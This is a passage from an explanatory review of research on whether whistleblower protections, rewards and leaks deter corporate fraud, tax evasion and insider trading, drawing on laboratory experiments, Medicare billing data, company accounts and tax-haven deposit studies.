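Mechtenberg and colleagues then ran the game with a rule that nobody who reported could lose their job. This increased reports of real violations from 64% to 89% among productive employees and from 76% to 97% among less productive ones. But it increased false reports by even more. When the employer had done nothing wrong, less productive employees reported 81% of the time, up from 23%, because a report saved their jobs. Among productive employees, false reports rose from 14% to 38%.

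Whistleblower protection produced more reports but did not reduce wrongdoing. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors investigated 65% of reports, down from 93%. As a result, the share of violations that escaped detection rose from 29% to 38%. Employers with less productive staff broke the rule about as often with protection as without it (39% and 38%). Among employers with productive staff, the rate rose from 42% to 56%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

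The payoffs help explain why. With 50 points to gain and a fine of 60, an employer who cares only about the money will break the rule unless the chance of detection exceeds 83%. That chance was 71% without protection and 62% with it. If prosecutors had kept investigating 93% of reports, the extra reporting would have raised it to about 85% with productive employees and 91% with the others, enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable. But the prosecutors' caution made sense. Investigating a real violation improved a prosecutor's payoff by 10 points, and investigating an innocent employer reduced it by 20, so investigating a report raised a prosecutor's expected payoff only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of reports that were true was 71% without protection and 58% with it.

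This looks like the problem of weak claims that Casey and Niblett described, but false reports only partly explain it. Mechtenberg and colleagues ran another version in which employees gained protection only if an investigation found a violation. False reports fell to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among productive ones, and 76% of all reports were true. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports, the same rate as in a version where any investigation gave protection regardless of its findings and only 54% of reports were true. Prosecutors seem to have become wary of reports from protected employees in general, even when those reports were more reliable than reports from unprotected employees had been.

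The result suggests that once the law encourages more reports, investigators need the resources and willingness to follow them up. Outside the laboratory, withholding protection until a violation has been proved is not an easy fix, because proof can take years and the employee may be out of work in the meantime.

Protection did reduce wrongdoing somewhat in a further pair of treatments, where the less productive employees were as productive as a replacement, so employers had no reason to dismiss them unless they reported. Without protection, these employees mostly kept their jobs by staying silent, and they reported 48% of violations. Protection raised this to 95%, and employers who had such employees broke the rule 32% of the time instead of 50%. Prosecutors again acted on fewer reports, so the chance of detection was about 62% either way. Employers may have reacted to the likelihood of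 a report without working out how often an investigation would follow. If real leaders do the same, protection might deter them for as long as they overestimate how often reports are investigated.

Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, warn that a company's internal reporting channel can do harm if reports don't lead to proper punishment. One possible reason is that potential offenders see they have little to fear.

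### Money, approval and conscience

People are usually more likely to report wrongdoing when they are rewarded for it. Schmolke and Utikal (2025), in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and Situational Determinants*, ran an experiment in which one player could gain at the others' expense, and tested both rewards for reporting this and fines for keeping quiet. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, write that even modest rewards made reporting more likely in this experiment.

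Butler and colleagues tested whether financial rewards still encourage reporting when other people can judge the informant, using 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved problems as a team to build loyalty. The manager could then double a shared fund either by solving hard multiplication problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six members of the public. Half of the fund went to the manager and a quarter to each employee, so the employees also profited from the crime. Reporting it cost an employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions an employee who reported also received $5, and in some the public could send the informant a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the crime cost them money.

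| What the public knew and could do | Employees willing to report without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its losses, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of its losses, could send messages | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of its losses, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of its losses, could send messages | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four settings. People did not appear to give up the money to avoid looking greedy, since the reward worked well when the public knew about its losses and could comment. When the public did not know about its losses, the prospect of messages made employees less willing to report, probably because they expected to look like snitches. Confidentiality may therefore matter more for an obscure accounting fraud than for one whose victims will be grateful. The exception in the third row is harder to explain, and Butler and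 colleagues only speculate, for example, that payment displaced a moral motive that was stronger when the victims knew of the harm.

Another experiment found that paying people to report can backfire. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. When Fiorin gave examples of the penalties absentees might face, 15% reported a colleague without being paid. Payment could reduce reporting here because people disliked being paid to harm someone. The subjects were real employees, which strengthens the warning, but they were reporting colleagues for missing work. Someone who knows that a chief executive is stealing may have fewer qualms about being paid.

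The Santa Barbara experiment provided much less evidence about deterrence than about reporting. Only about 8% of the 103 managers, or roughly eight people, broke the law. Managers broke the law less often when employees could earn rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with so few offenders, only a very large effect would have been significant. Managers who were worse at the multiplication problems were more likely to break the law, which fits the idea that people cheat when they cannot get the same result honestly.

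### Students, small stakes and chief executives

One objection is that none of these players had much to lose. In Hamburg, breaking the rule earned an employer about €3.30, dismissal cost an employee less than €3, and the researchers paid out for only three of the 30 rounds. They called the two choices "circle" and "triangle" and told players that a fictitious law forbade the triangle. Outside the laboratory, a chief executive may stand to gain a fortune but risk prison, and an employee may never work in the industry again.

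These experiments can still test whether a change in the rules alters behaviour, and in what direction. In Becker's account, wrongdoing depends on the size of the gain relative to the punishment, and a laboratory can reproduce that ratio with small sums. Some differences between the laboratory and the workplace also strengthen the case for protecting whistleblowers. Real employees have more to fear from dismissal than students do, so protecting them might increase honest reports by more than it does in experiments. A false report can also damage a real career, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in practice than in their experiment.

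Evidence from real cartels partly supports the reply. According to Bigoni and colleagues, the economist Nathan Miller found that cartel detection and deterrence both increased after the United States strengthened its leniency policy in 1993, as the laboratory results would suggest. A similar analysis by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996. Leniency therefore seems able to deter real firms, but a laboratory result cannot predict how well a particular programme will do so.

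The more serious weakness is that the players had few options. The employers in Hamburg could not choose their staff, hide the violation, bribe a witness or threaten anything worse than dismissal, and an investigation always revealed the truth. At least the first of these restrictions matters. Mechtenberg and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Reuben and Stephenson found that people reported misbehaviour less often in groups whose members had chosen one another. Real leaders select their inner circle, so an experiment that assigns colleagues at random probably overstates a leader's risk of being reported.

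Researchers can also recruit more realistic subjects, though they usually have to replace real payoffs with an imagined case. *Is a Uniform Approach to Whistle-Blowing Regulation Effective?* describes an experiment that placed 98 American and 84 German accountants in a fictional case of financial fraud, with and without rewards and protection from retaliation. Accountants are likely to witness such a fraud, while business managers more closely resemble the people likely to commit it.

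In *The Deterrence Effects of Whistleblowing Provisions, Corporate Governance Culture, and Machiavellianism*, Lowe and Reckers (2024) asked experienced business managers to estimate how likely someone was to report fraudulent accounts. They varied the incentives to report and the strength of the company's governance culture. Penalties designed to encourage reporting significantly raised the managers' estimates, while rewards raised them only marginally. A stronger governance culture also raised the estimates. Lowe and Reckers did not observe whether anyone committed fraud, but deterrence depends on how people judge the risk of being reported, and student experiments reveal little about how experienced managers judge it.

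Managers who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, saw less risk of a report. Rewards and penalties changed the estimates of only the less Machiavellian managers. If executives who commit fraud tend to be manipulative, new incentives to report will mostly worry people who were already less likely to offend, and the manipulative ones may not recognize the risk until someone reports them.

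## Fraud and tax evasion before and after the threat of disclosure rose

The business managers in Lowe and Reckers' experiment only estimated the risk of a report. To test whether that risk changes what organisations and their leaders do, researchers have compared hospital bills, company accounts, bank deposits and share trades before and after an event that made disclosure more likely. The reliability of each study depends on how well its comparison group represents what would have happened without the event.

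### Medicare bills after whistleblowers sued

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people, pays hospitals largely according to what they report about their own work. The False Claims Act lets insiders sue hospitals that overbill. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) estimated what Medicare would have spent on four practices if whistleblowers had not sued over them.

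The largest case concerned "outlier" payments, which Medicare adds to its fixed sum for each diagnosis when a patient's costs exceed a threshold. Before 2004, the formula for the threshold relied partly on the hospital's own past charges, so a hospital could collect more by manipulating its cost reports. In November 2002, a lawsuit accused Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company, of doing this. Tenet paid $788 million in 2006 without admitting guilt, and settlements with other hospitals brought the total to $923 million. Medicare was spending about $500 million a month on outlier payments when the suit began, and this later fell by more than half.

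Outlier payments had been rising quickly before the suit and might have continued to rise, so a before-and-after comparison would miss part of the effect. Leder-Luis instead built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other Medicare payments that had followed the same path as outlier payments before the suit. The estimated saving is the gap between this mix and actual outlier spending after the suit. Fraudulent spending often grows unusually fast, and few other payments grow that fast at the same time, so Leder-Luis also allowed matches with payments that had followed a similar path earlier or later. The estimated saving over five years was $17.46 billion, with later savings discounted at 10% a year.

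| Practice that whistleblowers exposed | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated outlier payments | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.90 |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Unnecessary hospital stays for a spinal procedure | $214 million | $281 million | $1.30 |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.10 |
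| All four | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |

Leder-Luis reports that savings averaged 6.8 times the settlement, although total savings were almost ten times total settlements. The 6.8 is the simple average of the four cases' ratios, so each case counts equally. The outlier counts for much more in the totals because it accounts for nearly half of the settlement money. It also accounts for 92% of the savings. The other three cases together saved about $1.50 per dollar of settlement, which is still a good return but a much smaller one.

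The estimated total saving also depends on how fast the fraud would otherwise have grown. If spending on the four practices had stayed flat without the lawsuits, the saving would be $5.56 billion, or about three times the settlements. If it had kept rising in a straight line, the saving would be $13.7 billion. Another version of the synthetic control, which removes shocks common to all payments in a given month, gives $27.6 billion. By comparison, Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on health-related whistleblower suits in 2018.

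The biggest doubt about the outlier estimate is whether fear of a lawsuit caused the whole fall. The formula that hospitals had exploited applied only before 2004, so a change in the payment rules may explain part of the fall. A lawsuit that leads the government to close a loophole does some good, but it prevents fraud by removing the opportunity rather than by deterring hospitals. Leder-Luis's estimate of the lawsuits' effect includes both deterrence and rule changes.

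The Botox case had no deterrent effect. Whistleblowers alleged that Allergan, the manufacturer, promoted the drug for headaches and told doctors to bill Medicare as if they had used it for approved conditions. About two months after Allergan settled, the Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraine, so the spending continued legally and the penalty had little future misconduct to prevent. Allergan may have timed its settlement with the approval in mind.

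These four cases are also among the largest successes, so a typical suit may not save Medicare seven or ten times what it recovers. Leder-Luis sorted Justice Department press releases into 54 groups of similar cases and studied the four with settlements above $100 million that were visible in the billing data. They account for about 7% of the money from health care whistleblower settlements. Only 36% of the health care suits in Leder-Luis's data recovered anything, and the median settlement was $1.5 million.

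Leder-Luis estimates the effect of whistleblower lawsuits rather than the effect of having the False Claims Act. Whistleblowers could also have sued over the payments in the control group, so if the Act makes all hospitals somewhat more honest, it lowers spending in both groups, and the comparison doesn't capture this general deterrence. The Act could therefore be more valuable than the four cases suggest. But government auditors might eventually have found these frauds without the Act, in which case it saved less than estimated.

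The $18.9 billion figure measures specific deterrence, but it covers many hospitals that nobody sued. Leder-Luis counted outlier payments to every hospital in the country, and those payments fell by much more than Tenet alone could account for. Some hospitals evidently changed their behaviour, or at least their billing, after seeing what happened to others. This makes the study more relevant to deterrence than a record of what defendants did after losing. Leder-Luis also cites studies of individual treatments with similar results. Howard and Desai found in 2020 that investigated hospitals performed fewer angioplasties, and Howard and McCarthy found in 2021 that enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices.

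### Companies whose own employees complained

Medicare's records show how much it paid for a suspect practice, but no comparable record exists for fraud against shareholders, so researchers look for suspicious patterns in company accounts. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, examined companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the US government. Signs of misreporting and aggressive tax planning at these companies fell significantly compared with control firms and stayed lower for at least two years after the year of the complaint.

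According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees complained of retaliation for whistleblowing between 2003 and 2010. They complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles such cases. Wilde told Newswise, in *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, that after a complaint, managers know the Securities and Exchange Commission and other agencies may look at them more closely. If so, even a complaint about someone's dismissal can discourage misreporting, because managers learn from it that a witness has started talking to the government.

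The main weakness is that employees are most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody intervenes. Comparing these companies with others removes this problem only if the others started with equally suspicious accounts. A company may also dismiss the managers responsible, which ends their misconduct without deterring anyone.

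The sample leaves out employees who reported and suffered no retaliation, and those who suffered it but never complained. Companies that treat whistleblowers well may respond differently to reports, perhaps by correcting the accounts sooner. Wilde's result concerns companies that had already received a complaint, so it provides little evidence about companies where staff have so far kept quiet.

### Company accounts after rewards became available

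A reward programme raises the threat of disclosure even at companies where nobody has yet reported anything, so it is a better test of general deterrence. The Dodd-Frank programme, which began in 2011, pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. But it covered all US public companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, solved this problem by finding companies that already faced the threat before the programme began.

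Berger and Lee compared companies that already faced a risk of whistleblowing under state False Claims Acts in 2008–2010 with companies that first faced a comparable risk when the Dodd-Frank programme began. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had False Claims Acts that covered financial fraud and rewarded whistleblowers. State pension funds buy shares in public companies, so a company that publishes false accounts may be defrauding the state. An employee in Texas could therefore, in principle, earn a reward under California law if a Californian state pension fund held the company's shares.

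They measured fraud with the F-score, a formula that the accounting researcher Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. Dechow's team studied companies known to have misstated their accounts and looked for what their financial statements had in common. The score draws on factors such as the quality of a company's accruals (revenue and costs it records before any cash changes hands), its performance and how much outside finance it raises. A high score means that a company's accounts resemble those of companies known to have misstated theirs. According to *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?* (Lee, 2017), Dechow's model correctly identified 70% of the companies that had misstated their accounts.

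Suppose the average score falls from 1.00 to 0.80 at newly exposed companies and from 1.00 to 0.95 at those that already faced a state law. The programme's estimated effect is the difference, 0.15, because other events in those years should have affected both groups. The actual estimate, from more than 1,800 companies between 2008 and 2014, was a relative fall of 12% to 22% in the probability of fraud, depending on the statistical model. If the Dodd-Frank programme also deterred companies that already faced a state law, this comparison understates its effect.

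Lee's dissertation, an earlier part of the same research, has a main estimate of only 7%. This differs from the 12% to 22% mostly because the figures measure different things. The 7% is the effect of becoming exposed to a state law between 2001 and 2010, measured with the F-score and a similar index, the M-score. The 12% to 22% is the effect of the federal programme on companies that had not been exposed to the state laws. Berger and Lee also re-estimated the effect of the state laws and found a fall of 11.5%, which is the figure comparable to the 7%. The remaining gap probably comes from changes in the sample and methods between the two versions. A fall of roughly a tenth is a reasonable summary for the state laws.

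Berger and Lee present 12% and 22% as the ends of a range of estimates for the same effect. Chicago Booth's article *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* instead attributes the 12% to companies under state laws and the 22% to companies newly covered by Dodd-Frank.

Berger and Lee combine the midpoint of their range, 17%, with an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that 11.2% of large US public companies are engaged in fraud. On that basis, the programme prevents fraud at about 1.9% of large companies, and the great majority of the estimated fraud would continue.

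Several other tests support a causal explanation. Eleven states had False Claims Acts that covered only Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Lee found that ownership by those states' pension funds had no effect on the fraud scores, as expected if whistleblowing, rather than pension fund ownership, were responsible. The main result also held when Lee controlled for changes in each company's headquarters state, which makes it less likely that local politics explains both the new laws and the improved accounts. In the later work, state laws had a stronger effect where whistleblowers stood to earn more.

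The size of the pension funds' holdings made no difference, although Lee had expected managers to be more aware of the state law when the funds held more of the company's shares. Lee concludes that exposure itself is what matters. But managers can fear a law only if they know it applies to them, and this one applied through a legal argument about shareholdings that many executives may never have heard. If they had not, something else must explain part of the fall in scores.

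The F-score is the most serious limitation. Because Dechow's team built it from detected frauds, it may measure the chance that a company both commits fraud and gets caught. Lee argues that the direction of the change in fraud would still be right. If the chance of detected fraud falls by 12% while the share of frauds detected rises by 10%, actual fraud must have fallen by 20%. The argument fails if companies respond to whistleblower laws by hiding fraud better, because detected fraud could then fall even if actual fraud did not.

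Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found that US companies became significantly less likely to commit financial reporting fraud after the federal programme began. Berger and Lee's result is therefore less likely to depend on the details of state pension funds, though Dodd-Frank made many other changes to financial regulation at about the same time.

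### Secret bank accounts after the first leak

News of a leak can influence people's decisions overnight, while a new law may take years to do so, if it ever does. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied customer files in 2002 and later sold them to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The public learned of the leak on 14 February 2008, when police investigating tax evasion searched the premises of Klaus Zumwinkel, head of the German postal company Deutsche Post, and detained him. Hundreds of other Germans came under suspicion.

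Johannesen and Stolper (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, know of no leak from a tax-haven bank before Kieber's. Customers of such banks had probably given little thought to the possibility. News of the leak therefore made people with secret accounts at many banks think they were more likely to be caught. Most of them were not in Kieber's files, so the leak is a good test of general deterrence.

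Johannesen and Stolper first compared foreign-owned deposits in 15 tax havens with those in 23 other banking centres. The havens generally did not share bank information with foreign tax authorities in ordinary cases of evasion, while the other centres did. Deposits belonging to households and companies grew at similar rates in both groups during 2007. In the first quarter of 2008 they kept growing strongly outside the havens but hardly grew inside them, which opened a gap of about 12% of their level at the end of 2007. The gap remained two quarters later. On average, haven deposits stopped growing rather than shrank, though Johannesen and Stolper call the change a flight of deposits.

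The financial crisis probably did not cause this pattern by hitting banks in tax havens harder, because deposits that banks hold with one another, which have nothing to do with tax evasion, showed no such gap. The US legal cases against Swiss banks, which began in August 2008, and the main international agreement against tax havens, which came in April 2009, were probably too late to explain it. But the deposit figures are quarterly, so other events in the same three months could have contributed.

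Share prices provide more detailed evidence because they change daily and differ between banks. Johannesen and Stolper studied the share prices of Swiss banks, or their parent companies, that US prosecutors later investigated for helping tax evaders or that later admitted doing so. In the four trading days from the leak, these shares fell 2.2% more than the market would predict. Larger banks lost more, so the fall weighted by bank size was 3%, or about $27 billion. Shares fell 6.1% at the eight banks that came under criminal investigation and 1.2% at the 30 that came forward voluntarily. They also fell further at banks that later paid larger penalties. This suggests that investors already had some idea which banks relied on tax evaders.

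Seven other Swiss banks, which had no known link to tax evasion, gained 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because with only seven banks the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so they could have lost as much as the banks under investigation. Those under investigation included UBS, Credit Suisse and HSBC, large international banks that could have lost value in early 2008 for many other reasons. But allowing for the general movement of European financial shares reduced the estimated fall only slightly, from 2.2% to 1.9%.

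Lower share prices might also reflect expected fines rather than lost customers. Johannesen and Stolper reply that the penalties Swiss banks eventually paid in the United States were much smaller than the $27 billion loss. The penalties they list total about $5.7 billion, roughly a fifth of that loss, though several cases were still unsettled when they wrote. Fines could explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it.

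### Smaller effects from later leaks

Johannesen and Stolper also studied 12 later events, including the publication of files from HSBC's Swiss bank and of the Panama Papers, which came from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. In their abstract, they describe the later effects as similar but smaller. The Max Planck Society reported no further significant effects in a press release (*The deterrence effect of whistleblowing*, 2022), but the full results show that this applies only to share prices and that deposits did respond.

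| Estimated effect | LGT leak, 2008 | Average of 12 later events |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits in tax havens compared with other centres, in the quarter of the leak | −12 points | −2.5 points |
| Shares of Swiss banks linked to tax evasion, after three trading days | −1.5% | −0.7% |
| The same shares, after five trading days | −2.1% | −0.4% |

The later fall in deposits was statistically significant. (A point is 1% of a country's deposits at the end of 2007.) The fall in share prices was significant on the third day but had shrunk by the fifth. So the abstract is right about deposits, and the press release is nearly right about shares. The later deposit result is less certain than the LGT result because governments were introducing new measures against tax havens throughout those years, and some may have coincided with leaks.

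Later leaks mattered less than the first, from LGT. Johannesen and Stolper think this is because account holders and bankers had already learned from the LGT leak that leaks could happen, so the later ones changed their beliefs little. They also found that the LGT leak attracted no more public attention than the others, as measured by internet searches for terms such as "tax evasion", so differences in attention do not explain its larger effect.

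On this view, the small later effects are consistent with lasting deterrence, since someone who closed a secret account in 2008 had no account to close in 2016. The view also suggests that the deterrent value of a disclosure depends on how much it surprises people. Leaders who already expect occasional whistleblowers may hardly react to another case unless it reveals something new about the risk.

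Two of the three later events with the largest share price falls fit this idea. In 2009, news broke that the Netherlands would join Germany in buying stolen bank data. In 2012, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia bought data from Switzerland despite an agreement between the German and Swiss governments meant to end such purchases. It was already well known that bank employees could copy files, but these two events showed that governments were more willing to pay for them than people had thought. The third event was the Panama Papers. With only 12 events, though, a few large falls could be due to chance.

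### Wrongdoing that moves or goes out of sight

A fall in one kind of wrongdoing is less valuable if offenders switch to another, but some apparent switching is harmless. One of the Medicare cases concerned kyphoplasty, in which doctors inject bone cement into a fractured vertebra. Most patients could safely go home the same day, but Medicare paid hospitals $6,000 to $11,000 for a short stay and only $500 to $2,000 for outpatient treatment. Whistleblowers alleged that Kyphon, which sold the equipment, encouraged hospitals to admit patients unnecessarily. After they sued, spending on short stays fell by an estimated $539 million over five years, while outpatient spending on spinal procedures rose by $258 million. Leder-Luis counts only the difference as a saving. Outpatient spending probably rose because patients were getting the treatment they needed in the cheaper setting, and Leder-Luis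 found no evidence that the change harmed their health.

The kyphoplasty result is also less certain than the total suggests. To test whether chance could explain it, Leder-Luis applied the same method to 30 other kinds of hospital stay that no whistleblower had challenged, and four showed a fall at least as large.

A hospital that replaces one false bill with another would be a bigger problem, and Leder-Luis's study could miss it. Leder-Luis calls the savings a lower bound because they leave out other frauds that hospitals may have abandoned out of fear. That assumes other frauds fell, but a hospital under pressure to meet a profit target might turn to a fraud that nobody has yet exposed.

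Such a switch could even inflate the estimate. The control mix for outlier payments was mostly "disproportionate share" payments, which Medicare makes to hospitals with many low-income patients, and whistleblowers later sued over abuse of those too. If hospitals that lost outlier income began to overclaim these payments, the control would rise and make the saving look larger than it was. The $5.56 billion estimate avoids this problem because it uses no control group. There is also some direct evidence against wholesale switching. Heese (2018), cited by Leder-Luis, found that hospitals prosecuted under the False Claims Act were less likely to overbill on broad measures.

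Companies can also escape a whistleblower law by moving. In 2010, New York extended its False Claims Act to reward people who report companies for underpaying state income tax. *The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws* compares companies exposed to New York's law with companies in neighbouring states, and finds that the law reduced state tax avoidance. But as Blumberg reports in *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*, companies that did little business in New York closed some of their establishments there, while those with a large presence did not. Venkat, one of the researchers, thinks that other companies' higher tax payments probably make up for what the state lost. Even if so, the country as a whole gained less than New York did, because companies that leave can carry on avoiding tax elsewhere.

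The law had more effect on companies that gave employees fewer stock options, possibly because options give staff a share in the profits from avoiding tax, much as a leader might pay accomplices to keep quiet. Much tax avoidance is legal, however, and a cautious company may give up lawful arrangements along with unlawful ones. The same applies to the aggressive tax planning in Wilde's study.

Depositors could take money out of a tax haven and still evade tax. If they moved it to other banking centres, haven deposits would fall and deposits elsewhere would rise, so the gap between the two would overstate the fall in haven deposits. For example, if the two groups were the same size, moving 6% of haven deposits would open a gap of 12 percentage points. The other centres shared information with tax authorities, which would make hiding money harder, but some owners may still have managed it. Others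 may have exchanged their deposits for shares and bonds in the same haven. Deposits make up only about a quarter of the financial wealth that tax havens manage, and the figures Johannesen and Stolper used leave out the rest.

Concealment is a particular worry with company accounts. Executives who fear that an accountant will report false revenue may meet their profit target in ways the F-score misses, such as postponing research or offering customers discounts to buy early. These tactics can hurt the company, but they are usually legal and need no accomplice. In that case the law has reduced fraud, though not the pressure to commit it. If executives instead keep the fraud and disguise it better, the score falls without any drop in fraud. Berger and Lee's results cannot completely separate these responses. Medicare is less vulnerable to this problem, because a hospital that still wants the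 money has to submit a bill for something.

### Senior leaders or their organisations

Most of these studies measure what organisations did without identifying who made the decisions. Tenet and Kyphon paid settlements as companies, and it is impossible to tell from Leder-Luis's billing data whether their executives stopped their own scheme or a compliance department stopped someone else's. This matters because shareholders bear a company's fines, so an executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit may risk a fine that would fall mainly on next year's shareholders.

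Berger and Lee expect both honest and dishonest managers to respond. A chief executive who has done nothing wrong may worry that someone in a distant subsidiary has, and will want to find out before a whistleblower reports it. Tighter internal controls would reduce fraud by subordinates and might make a leader's own fraud harder, but would have less effect on a leader who can override them. Lee found some evidence of tighter controls: auditors charged about 5% less after companies became exposed to state laws, perhaps because better controls reduced the auditors' risk. The later study of the Dodd-Frank programme found no significant effect on audit fees.

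The LGT leak is better evidence about individuals, since the people with secret accounts were risking their own money and liberty. At least one was a prominent chief executive. But they were evading personal taxes, which takes a banker and perhaps a lawyer, not the cooperation of a large staff.

The most direct evidence about senior leaders comes from insider trading, in which people use a company's confidential information to trade its shares. Raleigh (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, studied whether insiders made less money from their trades after the Dodd-Frank programme began. Insiders may legally buy their company's shares but must report these purchases. If their purchases regularly come just before the price rises, they are probably using private information.

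An earlier version, which Raleigh summarised for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020), covered 19,999 purchases by top executives between 2007 and 2014. Raleigh used three methods to identify the companies where the programme made the most difference. The main one was to pick companies that had lobbied against the whistleblower rules, on the theory that their leaders had something to lose. Raleigh also tried companies with weak internal reporting systems, and companies whose share price had risen when the law passed, which might mean investors thought they needed more supervision.

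All three methods gave similar results. At companies that had lobbied against the rules, the profit on executives' purchases fell by 0.05% to 0.10% a day compared with other companies. If that difference lasted a month of trading, it would add up to 1% or 2% of the sum invested. Insiders at the more affected companies also sold shares less often before bad news. In the published version, Raleigh concludes that protection and rewards for whistleblowers can deter insider trading.

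This is a demanding test because an executive can trade alone and leave few documents. With so few potential witnesses, the models would predict a smaller effect than for a fraud that involves a whole billing department. Raleigh's result suggests that the effect is not zero, but its size can't be compared with the effect on billing fraud, because one study measures daily returns and the other measures Medicare spending. Colleagues may know more than an executive assumes. For example, anyone who helped prepare a disappointing earnings announcement could notice that the chief executive had sold shares the week before.

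Raleigh's three ways of choosing companies have different flaws, so it is reassuring that their results agree. For example, companies that lobby against financial regulation may be larger or more closely watched than others, but companies with weak internal systems need not be. Lower trading profits could still have another cause, such as executives becoming worse at judging their company's prospects. The data also cover only trades that executives reported as their own. An executive who fears being reported by colleagues can pass inside information to a friend, whose trades will not appear in the company's filings.

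## Who reports, what happens to them, and what their reports achieve

Court files, news archives and investigators' records show who has reported wrongdoing, what harm they suffered for it and whether anyone acted on their reports. They contain much less about people who saw a crime and kept quiet.

### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck and colleagues revised their count of who reveals large US corporate frauds before publishing it. They started with shareholder lawsuits and dropped those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first revealed it. In 64 cases, the company's own management or board did, usually after a change of leadership or during a financial crisis. The table shows who revealed the other 152.

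| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

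The 2007 working paper credited employees with 19% of cases and auditors with 14%. Part of the difference between the two versions may come from short sellers, who rarely identify themselves. The later version credits them with 17 extra cases because bets against the company were unusually large just before the fraud came out. Employees were still the largest group in its table, but they revealed only 12% of all 216 frauds.

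The count credits only whoever first exposed each scandal. For the energy company Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the Enron whistleblower. Some journalists and analysts may have had secret tips from staff, so employees probably played a larger part than the table suggests.

Tips are more prominent in frauds that staff commit against their own employer. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they helped uncover about a quarter of all the frauds.

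Only 16% of these offenders were owners or executives, but their frauds cost a median of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. Participating examiners chose which cases to submit, so the survey can't show how common fraud is or what share of witnesses report it.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Both counts leave out frauds that nobody discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many there are. If *C* is the share of companies whose fraud comes to light and *d* is the chance that a fraud comes to light, the share of companies committing fraud is

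*F* = *C*/*d*.

Researchers can observe *C* but not *d*. To estimate *d*, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong reason to look for problems they might later be blamed for. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar fraud.

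If this scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, and they had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, the chance of detection in normal times is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. The results imply that auditors helped expose seven frauds at 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 at 2,404 other companies (0.6%), counting only frauds that began before the scandal and were exposed by the end of 2003. The ratio of the two rates is 0.29.

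The sample of 21 frauds is small, but 168 accounting restatements gave a similar ratio of 0.34. Combining the two, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of frauds come to light (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing this by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, detected or not.

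The estimate of hidden fraud is too low if some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden even under scrutiny, because the true chance of detection is then lower than a third. It is too high if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with. Dyck and colleagues compared them with other auditors' clients on eight measures for 1998–2000 and found no significant sign of this. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct in 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. The estimate may still count some mistakes as fraud, because nearly all these cases settled without proof of intent.

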